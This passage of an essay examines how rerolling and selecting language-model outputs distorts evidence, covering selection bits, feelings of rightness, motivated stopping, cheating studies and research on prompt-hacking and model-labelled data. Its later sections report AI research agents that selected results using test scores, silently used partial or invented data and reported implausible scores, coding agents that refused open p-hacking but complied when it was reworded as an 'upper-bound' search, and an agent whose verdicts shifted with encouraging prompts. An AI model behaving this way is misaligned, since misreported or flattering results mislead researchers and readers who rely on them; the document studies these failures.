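Choosing step by step takes far fewer passages than choosing among finished texts. With four draws at each of ten steps, she reads 40 passages. If she instead generated complete ten-passage texts and kept one that leaned her way throughout, she would need about 760 texts, or 7,600 passages, for the same 52% chance. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) call language models "multiverse generators" in *Multiversal views on language models*. A tree with four branches at each of ten steps has more than a million paths, and her choices rule out most of them before the model generates them.

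The three ways of counting give quite different totals for this text. Loom-style counting gives 20 bits for ten choices from four. If the curator kept the best of four by a fine-grained standard each time, the shift would be at most 9.2 bits, since Beirami and colleagues show that the best-of-n limits add up across blocks. If she cares only whether a passage leans her way, the shift is about 6.6 bits. Any of these would be a fair answer to how much she chose, so a number of bits isn't very useful unless she also explains how she counted.

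The example treats the passages as independent, but each kept passage influences the next, which is why *The Compleat Cybornaut* calls pruning "implicit conditioning". Suppose that after one leaning passage, the next leans the same way 80% of the time instead of 50%. Ten leaning passages in a row then appear in 7% of unselected texts, and in 92% of texts if she chooses from four draws at each step.

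Less intuitively, her total also falls when each passage influences the next. Suppose she rerolls each of ten passages until it leans her way. If the passages are independent, her selection contributes one bit per passage, or ten bits in all. If each passage influences the next, her selection contributes one bit for the first and about 0.3 bits for each of the others, or 3.9 bits in all. The finished text leans her way throughout in both cases. The lower figure is correct because the later passages are now more likely to lean her way without rerolling, but they do so because the model is continuing a text whose direction she chose at the start.

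Rarer views take more draws per step. If only one passage in ten leans toward the curator's view and the passages are again independent, four draws per step will give her ten such passages in a row in about one text in 43,000. She would need 22 draws per step to get them in 35% of texts.

Even a long session determines only a small part of the text. Janus recalls in *Cyborgism* that selection could control any feature of a text, but only a limited number at once. In one story, a character's questions led to an operating manual for a "Loom of Time", which described the kind of interface Janus wanted to build. Janus had been steering toward a revelation roughly like this, but had not expected a manual. This is consistent with a few dozen bits of selection, which can determine what a story is about but are far too few to determine its sentences.

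### Searches that led nowhere

Commenters on the Astral Codex Ten post disputed which choices belong in the total. One reader argued that Janus was measuring the finished text when the number should describe the search. A curator might get a decent result with four bits of selection, then look through hundreds of alternatives, like none of them and publish the original. The reader thought reporting four bits would be clearly wrong in that case, because the curator had picked the text from among hundreds.

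The reader's analogy was a well-known comic in which scientists test jelly beans color by color and announce that the green ones cause a disease. The reader asked whether ignoring the other 19 tests would be any more honest if the scientists had happened to test green first. Another reader replied that the bits do describe the process, since choosing one paragraph out of four adds two bits, choosing the next adds two more, and so on. This doesn't answer the objection, because it counts only the choices that led to the published text.

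The best-of-n formula is enough for the simplest case. The sociologist takes one draw, generates 100 more in the hope of something better, and returns to the first. She has kept the best of 101, which is a shift of up to 5.2 bits, even though counting along the kept path would give zero. The draws are independent, so the best one is equally likely to be in any position.

The objecting reader conceded that the lower count contains an important truth, that GPT-3 would have produced the text without any further searching. This holds for the sociologist's first draw, but anyone who took it as typical of the model would be badly misled. Beirami and colleagues show that the best of n draws beats an ordinary draw at most n/(n + 1) of the time, and exactly that often if paragraphs never tie. By her own standards, the text she kept is better than about 99% of what the model writes.

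An abandoned search doesn't always count, though. If she had sent the first paragraph to her editor before generating 100 more out of curiosity, none of them could have replaced it, so the shift is zero. Likewise, all 20 jelly bean tests count, in whatever order they are run, if the scientists would have announced whichever color came out significant, but only the green test counts if they had committed to reporting on green alone.

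How much the curator chose depends on how many texts she could have kept. Counting the choices along the path to the kept text measures this correctly if she explores every branch equally. Suppose she generates four paragraphs, continues each in four ways and keeps the best of the 16 results. The path shows two choices from four, or four bits, which equals log₂ 16. The count is too low if she searches harder on a branch that she later drops. If she had tried 100 continuations instead of four for one rejected paragraph, the path would still show four bits, but she would have been choosing among 112 texts, or 6.8 bits. A curator who has not deleted any branches from Loom's saved tree could count all the texts.

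### What the curator selected for

A bit count gives the amount of selection but not its direction. If one curator keeps whichever of four paragraphs best supports the sociologist's idea, and another keeps the one with the strongest objection to it, both report two bits.

More bits don't necessarily mean weaker evidence either. In the earlier examples, rerolling only the paragraphs that broke off mid-sentence left an agreeing text with a likelihood ratio of 2, while rerolling until a draw agreed lowered the ratio to 1. If three quarters of all draws break off, rerolling the fragments takes two bits. Rerolling until a draw agrees takes fewer, 0.7 bits if the sociologist's view is true and 1.7 if it is false.

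The service, rather than the curator, may do some of the selecting. When Basbøll's settings made it return the most probable of 18 candidates, this alone shifted the text by up to 2.8 bits toward what the model was already most likely to write.

A base model wrote Janus's essay *language ex machina* from little more than a heading, while Janus selected heavily among the branches and made occasional small edits. Janus wrote almost none of the words but says that the content "is very much due to me", and that most of the ideas are Janus's own or too similar to them for coincidence. Several readers found the essay profound, but one objected that "Curated babble is still babble", pointing to dead links, an invented quotation from the physicist Richard Feynman and a story about ancient Greeks who trained a goose to peck at number tokens in order. Janus had warned at the top that not everything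 in the essay was true. Janus's unusual aim was to reach certain concepts, so an invented quotation that led toward them could stay in.

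## The feeling of rightness as a stopping rule

The sociologist kept the seventh paragraph because it felt right. Most people who reroll would probably give the same reason, and the feeling determines both when they stop and what they select for. The value of the kept text therefore depends on what causes the feeling. She may have recognized something true about choirs, but she may also have enjoyed a sentence that reads easily or repeats what she already thinks.

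### What makes an answer feel right

In *Meta-Reasoning*, Ackerman and Thompson (2017) review how people monitor their own thinking and decide when to stop. They define the feeling of rightness as the degree to which the first solution that comes to mind feels right. Much of the evidence comes from a method that Thompson and colleagues used in 2011. Participants answer a reasoning problem as fast as they can, rate how right the answer feels, and then see the problem again with no time limit. When the first answer feels right, people spend little time reconsidering it and rarely change it.

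Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023), in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, used the method with 40 students, who judged whether the conclusions of 48 short arguments followed from the premises. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 5.35 for answers the students later kept and 3.86 for answers they later changed. They spent about 11 seconds reconsidering an answer they kept and 20 seconds reconsidering one they changed. In the second half of the session, they gave slightly higher ratings and changed 13% of their answers, down from 20% in the first half. They may have improved with practice or become less careful.

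A reroll is roughly the curator's version of changing an answer, so a strong feeling of rightness should make her stop.

The feeling of rightness depends partly on speed. According to Ackerman and Thompson, answers that come to mind quickly feel right whether or not they are correct. Stewart and colleagues tested whether the speed of thinking or responding matters by slowing the computer mouse so that each response took about three seconds longer. Ratings of the feeling hardly changed (5.12 with the normal mouse and 5.10 with the slow one), which suggests that people go by how quickly they think of the answer.

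A curator judges text she did not produce, so these results apply to her only indirectly. Ackerman and Thompson describe a closer case, in which people judged whether solutions shown to them for anagrams, equations and word puzzles were correct. They accepted a solution more often when it appeared 50 milliseconds after the problem than when it appeared after 150 or 300 milliseconds, whether or not it was correct.

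Other cues mislead people too. People judge pronounceable anagrams of "whine", such as HIWEN, to be easier than unpronounceable ones, such as HNWEI, but the pronounceable ones are harder to solve. Familiar subject matter can make people worse at logic problems but more confident. Their confidence rises even if the subject is familiar only because the experimenters have just primed them with it.

By the seventh draw, the sociologist has typed two sentences about choirs and read six paragraphs about them, and the seventh paragraph expresses an idea she had before she started. Familiarity and smooth prose would both make it feel right, whether or not the idea is true. This extrapolates from short puzzles to paragraphs, but the cues seem general enough to make that plausible.

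The cues are sometimes accurate. For example, problems that suggest two conflicting answers are harder than others, and people's first answers to them feel less right. Ackerman and Thompson conclude that such feelings are only as reliable as the cues they are based on.

### How standards change during a search

People also become less demanding the longer they work on a problem. At first they usually give an answer only if they feel confident in it, but later some give answers in which they have only 20% confidence, even when they could say "I don't know". Ackerman and Thompson call this the Diminishing Criterion Model. If rerolling works the same way, the sociologist's twentieth draw doesn't have to please her as much as her second. This would make her kept text slightly more informative, since a curator who sometimes keeps a draw she disagrees with destroys less evidence than one who never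 does. But rerolling takes so little effort that her standards may fall slowly.

The review also reports that people often gather more information than they need, even when they have to pay for it and it is useless. One explanation is that they are aiming for a set level of confidence, and any additional information raises their confidence. A curator who reads ten more draws about choirs could become surer of her idea, even though the draws contain no evidence about it.

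### Unwelcome answers get a harder look

Rerolling for quality is harmless as long as judgments of quality don't depend on agreement with the conclusion, but experiments suggest that people have trouble separating the two. In *Morally offensive scientific findings* (Clark, 2026), participants read scientific abstracts that were identical except for how morally desirable the conclusion was. Across five experiments with 7,040 people, those who found the conclusion offensive were more likely to dismiss the writing as incomprehensible and to deny that the research question was empirical. On a political or moral subject, someone who means to reroll only bad writing may therefore also reroll conclusions they dislike. The effect on the sociologist is probably smaller, because few people will find a theory about choirs offensive.

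Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied the stopping decision in 1992. The psychologist Dan Gilbert summarizes two of their experiments in a passage quoted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*. In one, participants believed they were taking a test for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. They put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it would turn green. Some had heard that green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they did not. The strip was ordinary paper, so it never changed color. Participants who hoped for green waited much longer to accept the result than those who hoped for no change.

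In the other experiment, participants judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards one at a time, and could stop once they had reached a firm conclusion. The information on the cards was very unfavorable. Participants who liked the student kept turning over cards, apparently looking for something favorable, while those who disliked the student stopped after a few.

Both groups saw the same evidence on the strip and differed only in how much of it they required. Waiting did them little good, because the strip could not change. The sociologist is worse off in this respect, because if she keeps drawing, she will eventually get an output that states her idea.

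Dawson, Gilovich and Regan (2002), in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task*, describe the double standard as two questions. People ask "Can I believe this?" about claims they like and "Must I believe this?" about claims they dislike. Almost any claim has some support, and almost any evidence has flaws, so people tend to get the answer they want to either question.

Their experiment shows that the harsher question can also improve reasoning. They told 44 students that their answers to a questionnaire placed them either high or low in "emotional lability", meaning how strong and changeable their emotions were. Each student then tested a claim that everyone in one of these two categories had died early. Four cards stood for four people, with a category on one side and an early or late death on the other, and the students chose two to turn over. If the claim was about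 people low in lability, the correct choice was the "low" card and the "late death" card, because only these could reveal someone low in lability who had died late. Most people overlook the "late death" card. Among students testing the claim about their own category, 46% chose correctly, compared with 10% of the others.

The sample was small, but the difference was large, and it points to a different flaw in the sociologist's method. Her objections to the first six paragraphs may be excellent, but she reads the seventh without looking for any. She could do better by imagining that a rival had sent it to her as proof of the opposite theory.

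Kunda (1990) argued that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can find a justification that looks reasonable. Rerolling weakens this limit, because someone who cannot think of a good argument for a view can have a model write arguments until one looks reasonable.

Studies of whether wanting an outcome makes people expect it have given mixed results. The evidence that wishes influence how long people search and how critically they read is a better guide to rerolling than the general claim that people believe what they wish.

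### Motivated stopping and motivated continuation

Yudkowsky names these two habits in the essay *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation*. Motivated stopping is ending a search because of a hidden reason to like the best option found so far, and motivated continuation is prolonging a search because of a hidden reason to reject that option. His example of motivated continuation is the statistician R. A. Fisher, a smoker and consultant for tobacco firms who insisted that nobody had established a causal link between smoking and lung cancer. Continuing is easy to mistake for a virtue because, as Yudkowsky points out, it is hard to argue against gathering more evidence.

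A reader's comment under the essay gives a purer case of stopping. If someone drops needles at random on a floor with evenly spaced parallel lines, the share that cross a line gives an estimate of pi. Lazzarini reported that such an experiment gave pi correctly to six decimal places. The commenter thinks that he chose a batch size likely to produce the fraction 355/113, which is extremely close to pi, and then ran batches until he got it exactly. If so, the needle drops were fair, but Lazzarini used the known value of pi, which the experiment was supposed to find, to decide when to stop.

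The sociologist continues through six paragraphs that don't suit her and stops at the first that does. Psychologists report both continuing and stopping in this way when they collect data, and *Measuring the Prevalence*, the survey behind the admission rates given earlier, suggests that they are less willing to admit stopping than continuing. It compared an ordinary group of respondents with a group that had an incentive to answer honestly. The incentive made little difference to how many admitted collecting more data after looking at the results, but it raised the share who admitted stopping early from 16% to 23%.

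Yudkowsky recommends suspecting motivated stopping when someone stops searching after reaching a comfortable conclusion while "a lot of fast cheap evidence" remains. By this test nearly every accepted draw is suspect, because another takes only a few seconds. His test for motivated continuation is less useful here. It applies to people who demand evidence that would take a lot of time and resources to get, but a curator who keeps rerolling asks only for another draw, which takes little of either, so her request doesn't look like an excuse.

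More draws would take little effort, but they would mostly show which way the model tends to answer. In no more time, she could reread the six discarded paragraphs as carefully as she read the seventh, or ask the model for the best case against her idea.

### Extra rolls of a die

Someone who picks the best of several random results may not feel dishonest. Shalvi, Dana and colleagues (2011), in *Justified ethicality*, asked participants to roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. Some rolled three times, supposedly to check that the die was fair, but only the first roll counted. Their reports looked like the highest of the three rolls. People who saw only one roll lied less. Seeing a desirable number on a roll that didn't count also made people regard lying as less unethical. Shalvi and colleagues conclude that people value justifications that let them lie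 for money while feeling honest.

*What Provides Justification for Cheating* (Bassarak, Leib and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people have to roll the extra numbers themselves to use them as a justification for cheating. In Göttingen, 181 students reported their first die roll and were paid one euro for each point they reported. One group rolled all three times. In the other two groups, participants rolled once and then looked at two results that another participant had rolled, using the first participant's die in one group and the other person's die in the other. Honest reports would average 3.5, and the highest of three rolls would average 4.96.

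| Who produced the second and third rolls | Average first roll reported |
|---|---|
| The participant | 4.35 |
| Another person, with the participant's die | 4.23 |
| Another person, with that person's own die | 4.43 |

All three groups lied, and the differences between them were not statistically significant. If the same holds for text, choosing from five drafts displayed side by side should be as tempting as pressing a retry button five times.

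The experiment supports this only weakly. Participants rated on a six-point scale how far they had produced the second and third results. Those who had rolled them gave an average rating of only 2.84, compared with about 1.7 in the other groups, so participants perceived little of the difference the experiment was meant to create. Bassarak and colleagues also had no group that saw only one roll, so the experiment cannot show how much the extra rolls contributed to the lying.

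Their data also raise doubts about the best-of-three explanation. In two of the groups, a test of the whole distribution found no significant difference from the highest of three rolls. But the averages in the table are all at least 2.5 standard errors below 4.96, the expected highest roll, which suggests that many people were honest or lied by less. If everyone had reported the highest roll, the reported first roll would correlate at about 0.72 with the higher of the other two. When Bassarak and colleagues asked participants for their other two rolls, the higher one had almost no relationship to the reported first roll (a coefficient of 0.01). Those answers earned no money, but someone who had lied about the first roll may have changed the others to match. Even so, the data make it hard to conclude that people simply reported the highest roll they saw.

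The participants in these experiments knew which roll counted, and they misreported it to someone else for a few euros. The sociologist who rerolls has broken no rule, because nobody told her that only the first draw counted, and she may mislead only herself. Someone who lies about a die still knows what the first roll was, whereas she may sincerely come to believe that the model's output matched her view.

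Of everything in the die studies, the excuse seems most likely to carry over to rerolling model outputs. A participant who reports the five from his third roll can tell himself that he really did roll a five. Similarly, the sociologist can truthfully say that the model wrote the paragraph.

### When the feeling is skill

Experienced editors can often tell that a paragraph is wrong before they can say why. So a curator can reasonably defend her rerolling by saying that years of practice have trained her ear and that she discards what sounds wrong to her.

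The psychology of reasoning gives this defense some support. A quick feeling can contain real information, and longer reflection often adds little. For example, a well-known puzzle asks for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people answer ten cents, but the correct answer is five. Ackerman and Thompson report that on problems like this, people have a stronger sense that something went wrong after an incorrect answer than after a correct one. They also report that people who reconsider an answer often keep it, so when the final answer is correct, it was usually correct from the start.

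A feeling of rightness can be trusted as evidence when it has been trained by feedback that is independent of the belief in question. For example, an editor who marks a passage as confusing can find out whether readers get lost there. Her sense of confusing prose has therefore been tested many times against reactions that did not depend on what she expected.

The sociologist has interviewed many singers, and they have often corrected her, so if a draw has an alto talking in a way that no alto talks, her discomfort probably comes from skill. But she has never found out whether people stay in choirs because somebody notices their absence, so her sense of what is true on that question has had no chance to improve. Neither praise from colleagues who share her theory nor agreement from further draws would improve it. She may be unable to tell the trained feeling from the untrained one by how they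 feel.

The difference matters even when the two lead to the same amount of rerolling. Suppose that exactly one of two explanations, the curator's own and a rival, is true, and that each appears in half of all draws regardless of which is true. A skilled curator keeps 80% of the draws that state the true explanation and 40% of those that state the false one. If she rerolls until she keeps something, the kept text states the true explanation two-thirds of the time. A kept text that states her own explanation therefore favors it by a likelihood ratio of 2.

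A partisan curator keeps 80% of the draws that state her own explanation and 40% of the others. Two-thirds of the draws she keeps state her explanation, whether it is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Both curators need an average of 1.67 draws for each one they keep, and both could honestly say that they kept what felt right.

The evidence in the skilled curator's kept text comes entirely from her judgment. The draws in this example carry no information about which explanation is true, so an unselected draw would have a ratio of 1. She could have provided the same evidence by reading one statement of each explanation and saying which seemed right. Even when the defense from expertise succeeds, the text is an expert's opinion, not independent support from the model.

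People's confidence in their own expertise is a poor test of whether they have it. According to Ackerman and Thompson, people who do badly on a task tend to overestimate their performance, and people who do well tend to underestimate it. Giving learners feedback on the accuracy of their confidence can make them less overconfident and may also improve their test results. But when students were trained on difficult logic problems, they became less overconfident without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A curator needs to be able to tell good draws from bad ones, and lower confidence would make her less sure of her choice without improving it.

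She can test whether what feels right to her is true. A colleague could collect 20 findings from singer surveys she hasn't read, reverse half of them, and have the model write a paragraph about each. She would then judge which findings had been reversed. Guessing would get 16 or more of the 20 right less than 1% of the time. A good score would still be better evidence of her sense of how singers behave than of her theory, unless some of the findings were about why people stay.

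### Data on people who write with models

CoAuthor, a public dataset from 2022, logs people writing stories and essays with GPT-3, including which of its suggestions they accepted. Researchers can use such logs to count how often a writer asks for new suggestions and how many she turns down, but not to learn why she turned them down. Accepting a sentence in a story also doesn't mean that the writer believes it.

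No published experiment seems to have measured whether rerolling changes what people believe. The closest evidence is Batista and Griffiths's number experiment, but its participants received one reply per round and could not ask for another. It therefore measured the effect of a biased source, not the effect of choosing among several replies.

A direct test would need three groups of people who rate how likely a claim is before and after reading a text about it. The first group would read a single draw. The second could reroll until satisfied. Each person in the third would read a text that someone in the second had kept, without being told about the discarded draws. People in the second group know about the draws they discarded, so if they discounted their kept texts properly, their ratings would change less than the third group's. If their ratings changed just as much, they would have failed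 to account for the rerolling.

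## False findings from selecting model outputs in research

Several experiments, mostly on data labeling, have measured how often selecting model outputs leads to false conclusions in research. Social scientists increasingly use language models for work that student assistants used to do, such as marking which tweets are hostile, and then run statistical tests on the labels.

Suppose the sociologist has 1,000 messages from people who stayed in choirs or left them, and a model labels each message by whether it mentions being missed. If the labels don't differ between the two groups, she can reword the prompt, change a setting or switch models, and have new labels within minutes.

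### Prompt-hacking

*Prompt-Hacking* (Kosch and Feger, 2025) argues that adjusting a prompt until the model's output supports a hypothesis is a new form of p-hacking, which it calls PARKing ("Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes"). A model's output depends heavily on wording, and there is no limit to the number of possible prompts, so a researcher who keeps adjusting the prompt can expect to find one that works. Researchers may do this without noticing, and readers can't detect it if a study leaves out the prompts that failed.

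Kosch and Feger consider prompt-hacking worse than p-hacking in one respect. P-hacking misuses neutral statistical techniques, but a model's training shapes its output, so even careful use of a model cannot guarantee a valid result. They recommend that researchers preregister their prompts, record every change and repeat each prompt to see whether the results are stable. They advise against using models at all for most data analysis.

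This is an opinion paper without measurements, and its advice is stricter than its argument requires. A researcher can still use a biased instrument if they know how biased it is, which they can estimate by comparing some of the model's labels with human ones.

### How often model labels give the wrong answer

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, made this comparison on a large scale. They took 37 labeling tasks that already had human labels and had 18 models repeat them with five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. They tested each one with the human labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. If the two tests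 disagreed, they counted the model's result as wrong.

| Error | Hypotheses for which at least one configuration produces it | Average rate for GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a difference where the human labels show none | 94.4% | 26.3% |
| Missing a difference that the human labels show | 98.1% | 31.7% |
| Finding the opposite difference | 68.3% | 4.3% |

The middle column shows what a researcher could get by searching, and the last column shows the risk for someone who uses GPT-4o with one reasonable prompt and isn't seeking a particular result. Baumann and colleagues call both cases "LLM hacking", so the term covers honest mistakes as well as manipulation.

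Searching through configurations makes a significant result almost useless as evidence, in much the same way as rerolling does. With GPT-4o and a single prompt, a significant difference appears 68.3% of the time when the human labels show one and 26.3% of the time when they don't, a likelihood ratio of 2.6. A researcher who tries every configuration can find a significant difference at least 96.2% of the time in the first case and 94.4% in the second, so the ratio is close to 1.

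A model's labeling errors create a false difference when they are more common in one group. Completely random labels gave a false positive only about 8% of the time, because random errors affect both groups equally. But a model might read affectionate messages as mentions of being missed, and people who stayed in a choir may write more affectionately. Labels can therefore be accurate overall and still lead to wrong conclusions. In one case, labels that scored 93% on a standard accuracy measure led to conclusions with a 50% error rate.

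Different configurations share many of these errors. When Baumann and colleagues considered only the seven best models, a search could produce a false positive for 69.7% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no difference. Those models gave a false positive about 27% of the time on average. If the errors were independent, trying 35 configurations would almost guarantee a false positive, but 69.7% is roughly the rate that four independent tries would give.

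The error rates assume that the human labels are correct. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, the model's result counts as a false positive, although the two hardly differ. False positive rates approached 70% for such borderline cases. But errors were also common far from the significance threshold, and the estimated rates changed little when Baumann and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the human results. The models are from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

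Using 100 human labels and no model labels gave a false positive rate of about 10%. Adding uncorrected model labels for the remaining texts raised it to at least 30%. Statistical corrections can lower the rate to about 5%, but they can also cause the researcher to miss many more real differences. The sociologist would do well to read and label 100 of the messages herself.

Researchers who use models in place of survey respondents make similar choices. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh lay out 2,592 combinations of choices such as persona, framing and temperature, and note that researchers usually don't disclose these choices.

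### Two effects that do not exist

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) chose two questions with known answers so they did not have to rely on human labels.

The first question was what share of peer reviews are AI-generated. The data were 100 reviews from 2020, before chatbots that could write them were widely available, so the true share is zero. The second question was whether a diet program works. For each of 100 people, the models compared two consecutive days of a food diary and judged which had fewer calories. A researcher promoting a diet program that began between the two days would want the models to pick the second day. There was no such program, and the second day had fewer calories for 49% of the people.

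Thomas and colleagues ran both tasks on 20 models with 11 combinations of prompt and settings. Some prompts favored the desired answer, for instance by describing the second day as a follow-up on which people might choose healthier food. Other combinations included a few worked examples, changed the temperature or submitted ten items at once. The researchers counted a result as false if a model labeled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

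By this standard, 23 of the 197 usable results for the reviews were false, as were 44 of the 184 for the diaries. Minor choices could matter a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labeled none of the reviews as AI-generated under any of eight combinations when it received them one at a time, but labeled 11% to 13% as AI-generated when it received ten at a time.

Three of the prompts openly favored the desired answer, but in the diary task they produced only 8 of the 44 false results. They gave a false result 15% of the time, compared with 27% for the other eight combinations. A researcher could therefore have obtained a false result without suggesting the answer to a model, by trying several neutral prompts and keeping the one that gave the desired answer. In the review task, the prompts that favored the desired answer were more effective and produced 10 of the 23 false results.

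Most of the false results for the diaries lean in the desired direction but would not pass a significance test, so they are weaker than the term p-hacking suggests. With 100 diaries, a model would have to choose the second day 59% of the time for the result to be significant at the usual level, and only two of the 184 results were that high. Thomas and colleagues set their threshold at 53% to detect small shifts.

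### Preregistering for the next model

Preregistration normally works because the data do not exist yet. But if a language model produces the data, the researcher can run the study in an afternoon, find a prompt that gives the desired result and then preregister that prompt as if it were untested. Anyone who repeats the study with the same prompt and model will probably get the same result, which makes the finding look reliable.

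The short plan suggested earlier, in which the sociologist writes down her prompt, the number of draws and what would count as agreement, has the same loophole. It works only if she writes it before trying the prompt. Otherwise, she could write it already knowing that the prompt produces her idea nine times out of ten.

Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers commit to a model that nobody can use yet. The researchers develop their procedure on current models, then register it with a rule for which future models are eligible. The rule might limit eligibility to certain model families and set a maximum price, and it has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. The researchers then run the study on the first eligible model released after registration.

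To test the proposal, Thomas and colleagues checked whether each false result also appeared when they used the same prompt and settings on the next model to be released. It did not reappear in 17 of 23 cases (73.9%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (72.7%) for the diaries. They also followed their own protocol, registering the study on March 25, 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. Of the seven combinations that had given a false result on the previous model, GPT 5.4, six did not give one on Grok 4.20. The exception was the diary task at a high temperature.

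A combination chosen blindly would also usually fail to give a false result, so these percentages should be compared with that baseline. In the diary task, 24% of all results were false, while combinations that had just given a false result on one model did so again on the next 27% of the time. Searching therefore gave the researcher almost no advantage on the new model, which is the protocol's aim. The small difference also suggests that many of the original false results were flukes. In the review task, the figures were 12% and 26%, so searching still helped somewhat. For instance, submitting ten reviews at once gave false results on three successive models.

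The protocol held up fairly well when Thomas and colleagues imagined a more cunning researcher. If the researcher registered the combination with the most extreme result, or the one that had worked most often so far, at least 60% of false results still failed to carry over. If the researcher considered only one company's models, at least half failed, though those samples were small. The protocol also didn't hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower more often, the next model confirmed the effect about as often as a second run of the same model did.

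The median wait for a new model would have been about ten days. Waiting without registering would not protect as well, because four of the six models released after the registration still gave a false result with at least one combination. A researcher could also register many combinations privately and reveal only the one that worked. Registries can discourage this by blocking near-duplicates or eventually making every registration public.

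Both tasks require a choice between two labels and use only 100 items, so it is unclear how well the protocol would work for longer answers. The protocol also suits published research better than private thinking. The sociologist could save her prompt for the next model, but few people trying to finish a paragraph will wait ten days.

### Research agents that select their own results

Some AI systems now carry out whole studies, from the idea to the finished paper. They can run many experiments and select which to report without a person choosing among the results.

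*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examines two such systems for machine learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Researchers in this field normally set some data aside and use it only once, to test the finished method. Someone who tries many methods on the test data and reports the best one will overstate how well it works.

To find out whether the systems did this, Luo and colleagues gave each system's selection step five candidate experiments, ranked from best to worst on the other data. In one condition, the test scores followed the same ranking. In the other, Luo and colleagues reversed them, so the worst candidate had the best test score. A system that ignored the test scores would have chosen the same way in both conditions.

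| System and candidate | Chosen with normal test scores | Chosen with reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, best candidate | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, worst candidate | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2, best candidate | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2, worst candidate | 0% | 49% |

Each system had a selection step that had access to the test scores and favored high ones. This was enough to bias the report, even without a favorite theory or an intent to deceive. The experiment tested only this step, with altered scores, so it doesn't show how many false findings the systems produce in normal use.

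Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system trained its methods on the test data or deliberately chose flattering measures of success. But both sometimes used only part of the data they received, or made up new data, without saying so in their papers. In one test, Luo and colleagues randomly changed 20% or 30% of the correct answers, so no legitimate method should have scored much above 80% or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist v2 still reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of 20 runs.

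A reader would have trouble noticing the selection from the finished paper alone. Luo and colleagues had a language model look for it in 200 projects, half of which contained it. The model was right 53.5% of the time with only the paper, barely better than guessing, and 70% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Even then, it still raised a false alarm for 27% of the sound projects. Saved records of discarded experiments help a reader for the same reason that a saved tree of draws would.

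General-purpose coding agents will also search for a significant result if the request is worded the right way. Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex, using data from four published studies that had found no effect. According to the documentation of *p-hacking-skills*, a software package for studying such searches, both agents refused when asked openly to produce significant results, and called doing so misconduct. Both complied when asked for an "upper-bound" estimate, obtained by trying alternative analyses and reporting the most significant one. They wrote programs that ran many analyses and ranked them by significance. The documentation suggests that agents should instead calculate the upper bound but describe it as the maximum of a search.

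The package also simulates searches that stop at the first significant result. In one simulation with no real effect, searching through up to 60 analyses in random order produced a false positive 68% of the time. Sixty independent tests would have produced at least one 95% of the time, but analyses of the same data tend to give similar answers.

Even mild encouragement can change what an agent reports. *Agent Sycophancy and Confirmation Bias* (2026) summarizes a test in which OpenAI's Codex judged whether published results were reproducible. When the prompt suggested that the results were reproducible, Codex's accuracy on reproducible results rose from 62.1% to 74.1%, but its detection of non-reproducible ones fell from 90% to 60%. If these are the shares of correct verdicts, Codex was 6.2 times as likely to call a result reproducible when it was than when it wasn't under the neutral prompt,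 but only 1.9 times as likely under the encouraging one. In a related study, encouragement raised the share of verdicts supporting a hypothesis from 10% to 90%. The agent ran the same statistical analysis but changed which results it reported.

The closest match to rerolling is running an agent several times with the same instructions. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock market data and the same six hypotheses. The agents chose different measures and reached substantially different estimates. Gao and Xiao kept all the results, but someone who reran the agent until it gave an estimate they liked would be rerolling a whole study.

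Keeping every run can make this variation useful. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* that agents reproduce much of the variation among human analysts while making the choices behind it visible. People can rarely say what they would have done with different data, but researchers can rerun an agent on different data and see what it does.

### From labels to paragraphs

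Most of these experiments varied the prompt, the settings or the model, so they are closer to the garden of forking paths than to rerolling. Baumann and colleagues used a temperature of zero, so rerolling would have returned nearly the same labels. Thomas and colleagues repeated a request only if the answer was unusable, which is a neutral reason to reroll.

For a large set of labels, rerolling is probably much less effective than rewording. Suppose the sociologist has 500 messages from people who stayed and 500 from people who left. The model labels about half of each group as mentioning being missed, but it labels roughly one message in ten at random. A reroll then typically changes the difference between the groups by about one percentage point, while she needs a difference of about six points for significance. Even the best of 20 rerolls would add only about two points. The random changes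 mostly cancel out, whereas a new prompt can change how the model reads every message.

With a single paragraph, differences between outputs don't cancel out, so one reroll can replace a story about a singer everybody missed with one about a singer nobody missed. The labeling studies and their error rates therefore can't show how easy it is to reroll a paragraph until it supports the conclusion someone wants. The studies do support the more general claim that a person can get a desired answer from a source with no stake in it by choosing which outputs to keep. The best example is the diary task, where neutral prompts produced false results without pushing the models toward them.

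None of the studies measured what anyone came to believe. Thomas and colleagues imagined a dishonest researcher, and Baumann and colleagues calculated what a search could find but did not measure how often researchers search. Someone who tries 11 prompts and reports one may know that the result is weak. Readers of the paper are more likely to be misled, because they can't tell whether the reported prompt was the first or the eleventh.

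## When choosing among many outputs is sound

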